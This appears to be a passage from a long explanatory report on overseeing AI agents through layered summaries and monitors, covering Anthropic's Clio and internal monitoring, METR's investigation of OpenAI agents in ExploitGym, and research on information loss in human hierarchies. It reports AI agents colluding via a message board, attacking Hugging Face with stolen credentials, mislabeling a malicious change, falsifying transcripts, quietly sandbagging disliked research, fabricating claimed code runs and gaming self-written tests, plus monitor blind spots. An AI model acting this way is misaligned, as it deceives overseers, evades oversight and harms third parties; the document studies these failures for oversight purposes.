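If a click farm spreads its work over 50 accounts, a system that summarizes one user at a time will produce 50 separate summaries. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, another Anthropic system, which looks for patterns across users. A model first writes a short summary of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Software converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called *k-means* then groups conversations with similar embeddings into clusters. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description. Finally, Clio groups the clusters into larger ones, with a few dozen at the top level, where an analyst can start and work down.

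Because software does the sorting, it can also count the conversations in each cluster. Summarizers don't have to pass the count up, so they can't turn "94 of the 100 agents" into "the agents". In one run, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic's investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed the accounts.

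The cluster titles lose detail at higher levels. In one public collection of conversations, one user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model, and another asked about metaphysics. Their lowest-level clusters had quite specific titles, but at the top level both conversations were under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst who read only the top-level titles would learn almost nothing about either conversation.

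Tamkin and colleagues tested the steps separately and together. People judged the summaries and titles in the first three rows of the table. The concerning conversations in those rows are real ones that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The last row comes from an automated test on conversations that a model had generated.

| What the test measured | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
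|---|---|---|
| Summary accurately reflects the conversation | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster has an accurate title | 99% | 96% |
| Higher-level cluster has an accurate title | 95% | 99% |
| Conversation ends up in the right broad category | 94% | 84% |

The raters read 200 conversations for the first row, half of each kind. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some of the user's requests, though the summarizer usually kept the more harmful ones. This is weak evidence that a summary would keep the line about backups, because a routine command stands out less than a plainly harmful request.

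For the last row, Clio sorted 19,476 ordinary conversations in 15 languages into 20 known categories, where guessing would score 5%. The 84% for concerning conversations is lower than any of the separate ratings. Tamkin and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the test itself, because Claude was reluctant to write concerning conversations and some categories overlapped, but errors adding up across the steps might also have contributed. Each category contained almost 1,000 conversations on average, so the test shows that Clio can recover broad subjects but doesn't show whether it can find something rare.

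The researchers say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that something is absent. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters with too few accounts. Anthropic turns this rule off for safety investigations, but that would not help much with a lone incident. The algorithm would probably put log 437 in a large cluster of similar jobs, with a title like "database maintenance".

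Clio has been more useful for finding what other monitors miss. Anthropic had a model score how concerning conversations were, then compared the average score in each cluster with how often its classifiers flagged that cluster. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. This comparison can't find harms that both Clio and the classifiers miss.

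### Summaries of a laboratory's own agents

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitors agents that work inside it. Monitoring models read part of the agents' traffic and flag suspicious exchanges. For one of the two main monitors, a second stage filters out 95% of the flags and uses layered summarizing to give a researcher about 30 transcript summaries a week. Across both monitors, researchers review about 50 transcripts a week.

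Anthropic tested this second stage by planting five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, and the stage surfaced four of them. This is close to the test an overseer would want, but with only five transcripts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to over 99%. The test also checked only whether a transcript reached the output, not whether the summary described the incident correctly. Anthropic regularly changes the filters without measuring how many incidents the new version misses.

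Two real incidents are more revealing. In both, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the second stage did not surface them. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on high-risk scenarios, though the company would have liked to see these cases too. Like a switched-off backup job, an accidental mass deletion matters to whoever owns the data, but a system that screens for sabotage can rate it as minor.

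The same pipeline did find several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took, and several cases of dishonesty that no other check had caught. So the layered summaries were useful for finding problems, even though a summary that reported no problems was poor evidence that there were none.

A case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how reassuring indicators can keep people from reading the source record. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, describes a group of agents looking for training data that appears harmless but makes a model misbehave. Staff followed their progress mainly through automated scores, the datasets they produced, and summaries. One agent was uneasy about the task, so it decided to polish existing methods instead of looking for new ones and wrote this decision in a notebook that all the agents shared. Other agents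 followed its example, while the scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

It is unclear whether the summaries omitted the decision or people overlooked it, but the agents had written it down where anyone could have read it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Claude should be free to refuse such work openly. An open refusal would also be easier for a summarizer to detect than work that is slightly less ambitious than it should be.

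Some failures happen before any summarizing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, one monitor covers 25% of the important actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of some other traffic. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all occurred in that thinly sampled traffic. In another case, an agent outside the monitoring deleted a large number of jobs, which was the only reason staff found out. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this because the monitoring kept no record. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that monitoring now covers most other internal use of its frontier agents.

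OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents works more like an alarm. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that a model reads sessions after they end, including the agents' reasoning, and sends suspicious ones to people. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs in about five months. It raised roughly 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none at the highest level, so at most about one run in 10,000 led to a moderate alert.

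### Can a short summary replace the research it describes?

Overseeing AI-run research is a broader problem than looking for misuse. An overseer might have to decide, for example, whether 10,000 research outputs show that a new model is safe to deploy. In July 2026, a group of researchers tested a toy version of this problem with 48 invented languages. A strong model studied 100 translated phrases in each language, worked out the grammar and wrote a short summary of it. A much weaker model then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. The weak model stands in for the human overseer, who has to rely on the summary because there is too much research to absorb. Every model also had a glossary, so the summary only had to convey the grammar.

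The best summaries came from Claude Opus 4.8 and were about 150 tokens long, or a little over 100 words. The weaker reader, Gemma-3-12B, translated 43% of the phrases correctly with one of these summaries, 40% with all 100 source examples, and 50% with both. The difference between 43% and 40% is within the margin of error, so the summary helped this reader about as much as the entire source record did, and the two together helped more.

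Being good at the task did not make a model good at explaining it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of the phrases correctly with the examples, not far behind Opus at 99%, but its best summaries helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples did. In one language, the word for "not" depends on whether the verb ends in a vowel, but Sonnet's summary said it depends on whether the subject is a living creature. So a laboratory can't assume that its best research agent will also write its most reliable reports.

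Summaries also helped models check translations, which matters because an overseer often needs to check work rather than do it. With summaries, Gemma could tell correct translations from incorrect ones up to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, translated no better with a summary than with the glossary alone, but the summary raised its checking accuracy from 51% to 64%. Beyond a certain length, longer summaries made Gemma's translations worse but did not reduce its checking accuracy.

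The researchers also scrambled the word order in some of the examples. When the examples conflicted, Opus often declined to state a fixed word order. Sonnet continued to state one even when half the examples were scrambled, so its answer didn't convey the uncertainty in the evidence.

These scores are less informative about rare facts. A rule that affects one of the 40 test phrases can change the score by at most 2.5 percentage points, so a summary could omit it and still score highly. When there was too little space for every rule, the researchers gave summarizers credit for choosing the rules that covered the most examples. That is sensible for grammar, but in monitoring it would favor the routine jobs over the switched-off backups. The researchers warn that a summary may leave out findings that are rare but important.

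They also assume that the summarizer isn't *scheming*, meaning secretly working against the overseer, and say that summaries would not help if it were. The experiment has only one level of summaries, each written directly from the examples, so no model had to merge several summaries or decide which of their findings to drop.

Merging research would bring further problems. The UK AI Security Institute warns that even correct results could be combined into an overconfident safety assessment, and that AI systems with shared training may produce more closely related outputs than human researchers do. In the toy study, the corrupted examples contradicted both the correct ones and each other, which gave Opus a reason for doubt. If 100 research reports all contained the same mistake, a summarizer would find no such contradiction among them.

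## What happened when investigators read agent transcripts through AI analysts?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran many AI agents through a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve within the rules, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

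Three investigators then had to work out from the records what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety research organizations. METR reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run its models, or about $300 per transcript.

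At Brysbaert's average reading speed, one person would need about 52 hours to read a transcript of a million tokens. If all three investigators had read for 12 hours a day, they would have finished about four transcripts of that length. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute, an amount that would take one person more than two years of nonstop reading.

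### From transcripts to a 91-page report

AI analysts did most of the reading. They were agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they often managed nested trees of sub-agents. Their main method was a *sweep*, a search of all the transcripts for one kind of behavior. A finding went through three steps:

1. A model read each transcript in pieces and listed the entries that best showed the behavior. It explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
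2. An analyst read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, sometimes told a sub-agent to read a whole transcript, and wrote up its conclusions with the most noteworthy examples.
3. The investigators read the write-ups, looked at some of the original passages and wrote their own report.

This is much like a three-level summary tree. It had one advantage over the company's tree because each sweep started from a question, as in the trial where Wu and colleagues attached a question to every summarizing step.

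The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. At 400 words a page, that is about 28 hours of reading, and METR found the write-ups often hard to understand and poor at highlighting the most important findings. The investigators ran twelve sweeps on the full set of transcripts. They had little time to read or use the results of three, which covered large joint projects, team structures and evading security checks. A finding could therefore make it through two levels of AI summarizing and still go unused because the investigators ran out of time.

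Some information was lost after the analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the published report is 91 pages long and that OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only July 7 to 13. Their private report to OpenAI had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 for intellectual property reasons, so the investigators paraphrased others and put special brackets around the parts they weren't sure they had understood. METR says that the text notes any other removal by OpenAI that was important to the conclusions.

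### What the analysts got wrong

One AI analyst missed a large amount of data when it made an early draft of a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators could at least check the claimed differences, but a chart with missing data can look complete.

The most telling error was in an analyst's account of an attacking agent that used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face code repository. The change was part of the attack, but the agent labeled it as temporary diagnostics. The analyst did not clearly say that the agent had been malicious and deceptive, which made the account substantially misleading.

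The investigators then had a second analyst review the episode. It suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board and, as far as the agent knew, might also have had approval from the repository's owner. But the board consisted of other agents, many of them taking part in the same attack, and their approval did not make the act less malicious. The second review was a weak check because the second analyst made the same kind of mistake as the first. METR saw no sign that either analyst was lying.

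Missing context caused other misunderstandings. The first message on the main board read, in full, "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The investigators initially thought that "PHASEONE" meant a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, usually referring to an agent that had organized much of the cheating. "The nightly" in log 437 was misleading in the same way, but misreading "PHASEONE" hid one of the main participants.

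The investigators also did some of their writing away from OpenAI, without access to the transcripts. In one episode they added after leaving, other agents pressed an agent to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chance of passing the test. The agent's reasoning suggests that it agreed, but the analyst's write-up did not make clear whether the analyst had confirmed that the agent went ahead. Without the transcripts, the investigators could not check, so they could only report that this was uncertain.

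### Why spot checks were not enough

The investigators tried to check the analysts' work by hand. But a message or a piece of reasoning was often hard to interpret without a lot of the surrounding text, so checking one sentence in a write-up could mean reading a long stretch of a transcript. As a result, the investigators had to defer substantially to the analysts.

The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, including some chosen at random, but an AI analyst had usually picked out the passages they read. Reading a passage could show that the analyst had described it badly, but not that the analyst had overlooked a more important one. The choice of passages also shaped the investigators' overall impression. GPT-5.6 Sol took a charitable view of the agents it read about, and METR worries that the model may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated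 they were.

Even simple counts depended on how the analysts applied a definition. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates used looser criteria that also covered some other kinds of tampering, and came to around 50%. An overseer who saw only one of these numbers could easily miss how much it depended on the criteria.

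Roughly 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not question. GPT-5.6 Sol also served as an analyst, and the risk that it lied in that role most weakens findings that something was rare. If an analyst reports that an agent lied, it can cite the passage for a person to check. But the investigation also found that hardly any agents tried to deceive people, and there is no passage a person can look up to confirm that. This finding rests largely on sweeps by GPT-5.6 Sol.

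Hugging Face also used AI analysts, but from a different developer. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes running them over a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The Stack reports that the security team chose GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the safeguards on American models failed to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it access without those safeguards. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the attackers' actions failed, so the analysts had to find the few useful ones.

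Using another developer's model as the analyst keeps a model from reviewing its own transcripts, but it may not remove the bias toward charitable interpretations. Much of a transcript consists of the agent's own reasons for what it did, and any model that reads enough of them might start to accept them.

Despite these problems, METR thinks a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. It also believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But three people did not have enough time to examine all the evidence, so the realistic alternatives to using AI were to examine a tiny part of it or to publish much later.

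### Checks that had a definite answer

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had already found that AI agents could complete large software projects when progress was easy to verify, but did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgment. The investigation fits that pattern. Deciding whether an agent meant to deceive someone takes judgment, but once an analyst has found the place in the transcript, a person can easily confirm which agent wrote a message.

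The investigators tested how much evidence they were missing. By their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analyst look for the transcripts in which agents had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analyst found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. In a larger test of its own, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the agents' activity.

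OpenAI then provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages. This time the analyst found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, and METR believes it found the right agent for another six. This result would be unlikely if the agents in the dataset had written less than about 95% of the messages.

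The test worked because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events, and because the messages to look for were picked at random, not by an analyst. An analyst that searched carelessly would have made the dataset look less complete than it was, as happened with the first 15 messages. But the test measured only how much of the source record the investigators had, so the result would have been just as good if the analysts had understated every malicious act.

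The investigators also tested their timeline. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the analysts estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. The investigators then hid these known times one at a time and compared each with the estimate from its neighbors. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so the hidden times had other known times nearby.

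### When the transcript itself is false

All of these checks rely on the transcript being a true record of what the agent did. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had deliberately falsified parts of the record. They wanted to fool an automated scorer they expected to read the transcripts, although OpenAI wasn't using one.

The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to recognize. The real number is probably somewhat higher, since the sweep missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR can't exclude subtler falsifications that left no trace. It argues that these would have required a large leap in sophistication, and that some intermediate cases should have turned up. The argument is reasonable, but it again depends on analysts having noticed the intermediate cases.

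Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, often because its software environment had reset. One agent saw messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. METR estimates that its dataset contained a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, even though it included nearly all the agents involved.

A false log is worse for a summary tree than a bad summary, because the summaries at every level can be faithful to the log and every checker can approve them, even one who reads the source record. If the agent in log 437 had falsified its log to show that the backups were running, the overseer could have discovered the truth only by looking at the backups. The agents in the incident did leave some evidence in their written reasoning, which they didn't seem interested in altering. Some of them commented there on how well a falsification had worked.

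### How the investigation compares with current guidance

*Scanners* are tools that search logs for particular behavior, much like METR's sweeps. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives advice on using them. The guide comes from the UK AI Security Institute, with contributors from METR, RAND, the institute's American counterpart and others. The table compares some of the advice with what the investigators did.

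| Advice | The investigation |
|---|---|
| Read some transcripts by hand before automating | Investigators read parts of many transcripts, mostly parts that analysts had picked |
| Make the scanner cite the passages it relies on | Each sweep listed specific entries and explained them |
| Compare the scanner's results with human labels | Investigators made spot checks, which were difficult |
| Review a sample of what the scanner did not flag | Follow-up work turned up some missed cases |
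| Check whether the scanner favors similar models | Investigators noticed a charitable bias but used GPT-5.6 Sol for nearly all the analysis |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the guide is mainly for planned research and the investigators had six days. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that their advice rests largely on informal experience. They leave open how quickly scanners become less reliable as transcripts get longer, and how many human labels are enough. In their worked example, a scanner for agents that refuse a task agreed with a researcher's labels 99% of the time, but refusal is much easier to detect than deception.

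Reading a few transcripts by hand first can quickly reveal a common problem. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting hacking tasks. Staff read a small selection and noticed that one model kept refusing. Simple counts then showed that it had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its low score was weak evidence about its ability.

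*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that searches for rare incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, miss as little as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. There will be few real cases, so a person can sort them from the false alarms by hand. METR's sweep for agents that considered alerting a human worked this way. It returned ten candidates, and the investigators judged that between three and six were genuine. None of those agents alerted anyone. Reading the ten candidates doesn't reveal how many others the sweep missed.

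Kirgis and colleagues also show how well AI readers can do when people can check everything. They had models look for faults in a 50-task test of airline customer service, then checked each task by hand. Half the tasks had errors or ambiguities. Without those tasks, the agents' average score on a strict measure of reliability rose from 20.8% to 40%.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behavior in a limited stretch of text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. A model that is unreliable as an agent may therefore still be a competent reader of logs. They make this comparison in reply to the objection that AI judges who read the logs need judges of their own, and so on without end.

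The investigation supports this only in part. When the investigators asked an analyst to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, it found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up. Narrower sweeps were more useful, but they require someone to know what to look for. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified transcripts, and the investigators added a sweep for tampering only after follow-up work had uncovered the first examples. Besides answering narrow questions, METR's analysts also directed sub-agents, chose examples and drew conclusions, which are long tasks of the kind that agents do less reliably.

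## What do human hierarchies show about reports passed upward?

METR's investigators mostly read conclusions that AI analysts had drawn, because the evidence would have taken years to read. Managers have long relied on their staff's conclusions in the same way. March and Simon (1993) called this problem *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations*, a classic of management theory first published in 1958. It happens when somebody draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence.

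The level 2 summarizer absorbed uncertainty when it turned "may have restarted" in log 437 into "restarted". But uncertainty absorption doesn't require a mistake. If somebody had checked the server and found the backups running, the summary could have used the same words. The next reader can't tell from the text whether anybody checked, and can only decide how far to trust the writer. That reliance gives the writer a lot of influence over a decision that formally belongs to somebody else. No large organization can do without uncertainty absorption, though, because a chief executive who received all the evidence would have no time to decide anything.

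### The foam strike on Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing, damaging its heat shield. Sixteen days later, hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report describes how the engineers' analysis of the strike reached the managers in charge of the flight.

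Managers had called off attempts to get pictures of the damage, so the engineers used a program called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris cuts into the shuttle's protective tiles. Crater predicted that the foam could go right through them. The engineers discounted this, partly because the program tended to overestimate damage in tests with small debris. But they estimated that the foam was 640 times as large as the debris in those tests.

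Both facts were on one slide, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The title suggests a margin of safety, while the difference in size was in small type at the bottom. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realizing it concerned a threat to the crew's lives.

On January 24, the engineers presented their work to a manager, who then summarized it for the team running the mission. He mentioned uncertainty about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. After a short exchange, the head of the team summed up by saying there was no danger to the flight, without mentioning the uncertainty. The board concluded that key explanations and supporting information drop out as analysis moves up a hierarchy.

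Filtering was only part of the problem. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, so the managers already expected good news, and the engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe. The fatal hole was in the front edge of the wing, which isn't made of tiles, so a clearer slide about tiles might not have saved the crew. The board examined this chain of reports because it ended in disaster, while nobody investigates the equally compressed reports that managers receive every day without harm.

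### Formulas for what gets lost between ranks

In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years at the US State Department, compared reporting up a hierarchy to the game of "whispering down the lane". In a passage that Econlib quotes, he argued that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. That can't be literally true of the share of a message that is wrong, because that share can't exceed 100%. Instead, the correct share shrinks exponentially. If every rank correctly passes on 90% of the correct information it receives, 81% of the original is left after two ranks and 73% after three.

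Tullock also saw that the people at the top have limited capacity. According to Coyne in *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*, they would need hundreds of times as much talent to process everything their subordinates know. Tullock's main remedy was to let lower ranks make more decisions, which shortens the chain. In the company with 1,000 agents, whoever reviews log 437 could order the backups turned back on without the line having to reach the top. This can't help with the 60 skipped tests, because their pattern isn't visible at the lower levels.

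In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) put more weight on motives. Officials want promotion, security and success for their favorite policies, so they distort what they tell their superiors. He argued that, under many common conditions, these distortions build up from rank to rank instead of correcting themselves. Top officials then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

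Errors build up more when they all run in the same direction. Suppose a project is ten weeks late, and each of five ranks reports the delay as 10% shorter than it heard. The people at the top then hear that the project is about six weeks late. If each rank were as likely to exaggerate the delay as to play it down, the errors would often partly cancel. Downs offered these claims as hypotheses, without data, in a short conference paper that condensed a 180,000-word book.

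Oliver Williamson turned the idea into a formula in 1967. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, set out his model. Let a be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. With n ranks and the same loss at each step, the top's control over the bottom is

A = a^(n − 1)

The loss can differ from step to step. If 90% of the instructions survive the first step and 95% of those survive the second, 85.5% arrive intact. The formula combines losses in both directions, because information gets worse on the way up to managers and their orders get garbled on the way down.

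Williamson used it to explain why firms don't grow forever. If each manager supervises s people, an extra rank multiplies the number of workers by s but the useful output only by a × s. With s = 10 and a = 0.9, the firm pays ten times as many workers and gets nine times the output. Its wage bill per unit of output is

w × s/(s − b) × (1/a)^(n − 1)

where w is a worker's wage and b is how many times as much each rank earns as the one below. Only the last factor depends on the number of ranks, and it rises by about 11% with each one. Eventually another rank costs more than it earns. Wider spans of control would mean fewer ranks, but then each manager has less time for each subordinate. Fan-in poses the same trade-off in a summary tree.

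Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn conjecture that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its leaders lack the information even to diagnose what is wrong. They support this with a computer simulation, which shows what follows from their assumptions, not what happens in real firms.

The most disputable assumption in all these models is that nothing along the way repairs the losses. Marris and Mueller objected in 1980 that effective monitoring could shrink errors, and that errors add up instead of multiplying. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both points. On monitoring, they reply that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true if a manager has only the copy, but a manager who visits the workshop has a second source and can correct errors in the reports passed up. Whether errors add or multiply hardly matters for a short chain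 with small losses. At 5% per step, four steps lose 20% by addition and 18.5% by multiplication.

### Chains of honest people

Williamson took his evidence that messages decay from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, whose 1932 book describes chains in which each person retold what the previous one had passed on. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and opinions and conclusions sometimes turned into their opposites. Participants could be quite satisfied that they had left out only unimportant details. In another chain, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each from the previous drawing, and the result was recognizably a cat. Bartlett's storytellers worked from memory, so their losses don't reliably indicate how much a summarizer would lose with its input in front of it.

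In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd et al., 2015), chains of ten people passed on information about a risk. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different between chains. People passed on the impression of danger more faithfully than the facts, because they changed the message to fit what they already thought and so influenced everyone after them. In simulations of this process, small biases became extreme even when the original message contradicted them. A report relayed through many people may therefore still convey a strong sense of danger or safety after it has lost the facts that could justify it.

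Whether alarm or reassurance spreads faster seems to depend on the situation. In the experiments in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players could send their neighbors signals of danger or safety, and sometimes one player knew that a disaster was coming. Safety signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the reassurance was false and the danger was real. The players were in a network rather than a hierarchy, but an overseer should worry about the same imbalance.

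*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) reports the human experiment most like a summary tree. Paid online workers shortened 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, in five steps, to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and 64 characters. A different person did each step and saw only the previous summary. Each abstract went through eight of these chains. For comparison, other workers wrote eight summaries of each length directly from each abstract. Both sets had the same length limits, so the difference between them comes from the chain.

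The researchers broke each abstract into facts, and three workers judged whether a summary captured each fact fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it. Chain summaries did worse than direct summaries, and they did worst on the most important fact. For a given length, they stated a study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers died more often, but that the association reversed after adjustment for smoking and other differences. This reversal became harder to follow as the summaries got shorter, and the final summary in one chain contradicted the study.

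The next table shows what the fully captured facts were about, as a percentage of all fully captured facts.

| Subject of the fact | Chain, 500 characters | Direct, 500 characters | Chain, 64 characters | Direct, 64 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 38% | 35% | 29% | 14% |
| Treatment or exposure | 34% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| Outcomes measured | 17% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Conclusion | 10% | 14% | 4% | 13% |

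When summaries were down to about ten words, people who could see the whole abstract mostly dropped the participants and kept the conclusion, while people at the end of a chain kept details about the participants and lost the conclusion. Summaries at level 3 of the company's tree also have ten words for each log.

Each step in these chains halved the text, while the shortest direct summaries compressed it about 31-fold in one step and still did better. This agrees with what Liu found for the stronger language-model agents, and suggests that the number of steps can matter more than how much each one shortens the text. But paid workers wrote these summaries from difficult medical prose, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes at each step.

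A single value of a in Williamson's formula doesn't fully describe the process, because the chance that a fact would survive one more step fell along the chain, even though every step shortened the text by about half. Among workers who summarized the original abstracts, those who did well on a medical quiz lost significantly fewer facts than those who did badly. In the chains, the difference was not significant, perhaps because earlier workers had already introduced the errors. If the same holds for AI, a company with one excellent summarizer and several mediocre ones should use the excellent one on the logs rather than on the final report.

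Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked separately at chain summaries written from the best summary of the previous round. These preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as direct summaries did, though not the conclusion or the main treatment. Chains may have done well here because a good short text is easier to summarize than a long one full of jargon. But the researchers could identify the best summary only because they had checked every summary against a list of facts from the original.

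Summaries that reused more of the original's key phrases lost less meaning at the next step. But extracts did badly in Ou and Lapata's tests on books, probably because a few phrases can convey the main finding of a one-page abstract but not the plot of a novel.

### Reporters with something to lose

Unlike the people in these experiments, employees often have a reason to mislead others. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed software project managers about the reports they gave their superiors. The managers biased 60% of these reports, and the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

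An unbiased report can still be wrong, because managers misjudge their own projects. Using a mathematical model, Snow and colleagues estimated that only 10% to 15% of the *biased* reports were accurate, when a manager's pessimism happened to cancel an optimistic error. The 60% figure comes from the managers' own accounts, so it may be inaccurate, and people are more likely to understate how often they bias reports than to exaggerate it.

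The usual objection to the models of Tullock, Downs and Williamson is that superiors know reports are distorted and defend themselves, for example by discounting reports that are likely to be rosy. To do this well, they need to know which managers distort their reports and in which direction. If 60 of 100 reports are accurate, marking down all 100 makes those 60 worse. Discounting also can't restore missing facts. An overseer who suspects that "storage work finished" is too optimistic still has no reason to think of backups.

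Superiors can also get reports from rival sources. Downs argued that superiors need duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle ranks to find out how much the official channel distorts information, even though these arrangements look inefficient. A rival source helps most when it has different information or different interests. Two departments that would both suffer from bad news may give the same reassuring account. Duplicate reporting is also a possible remedy in summary trees.

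The third defense is to inspect the work directly. Tullock recommended random checks, reasoning that subordinates who don't know which part of their work the boss will examine have less reason to neglect any of it. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that if employees can't tell when someone is watching, extra ranks put no limit on a firm's size. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider this refuted. That dispute is about effort. Surprise checks give people a reason to work hard and report honestly, but they can't make an honest person notice that a detail matters. The inspection itself has to find the detail. Pictures of Columbia's wing might have done so, so it mattered a great deal that managers called off the attempts to get them.

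### What changes when the reporters are AI agents

Training can create a pressure on AI models similar to the one careers create for people, even though the agent in log 437 has no promotion to lose over the backups and the model that summarizes its log has no department to defend. If a grader gives higher scores to runs that end in a report of success, and can't always tell whether the success is real, training will reward false reports as well as true ones. In the ExploitGym incident, some agents falsified their transcripts to fool an automated scorer.

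Agents also overstate to users what they have done. In April 2025, the research organization Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users challenged the claim, it frequently made up more details to defend it. A summarizer that relied on such an agent's final message would report that tests had been run even if they had not.

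*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an agent's own evaluation can differ from its results. Agents had to build AI systems for business tasks such as reviewing invoices or rebooking flights. They wrote their own tests and kept a new version of a system only if it scored higher on them. The researchers then scored the systems on tests the agents had never seen.

In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the agent's own scores rose by an average of 16.9 points, while the scores on the hidden tests rose by 3.2. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. But in six of the 24 attempts at improvement, the agent's own score rose and the hidden score stayed the same. In one build for reviewing invoices, the agent's own score rose by 54.9 points and the hidden score didn't change.

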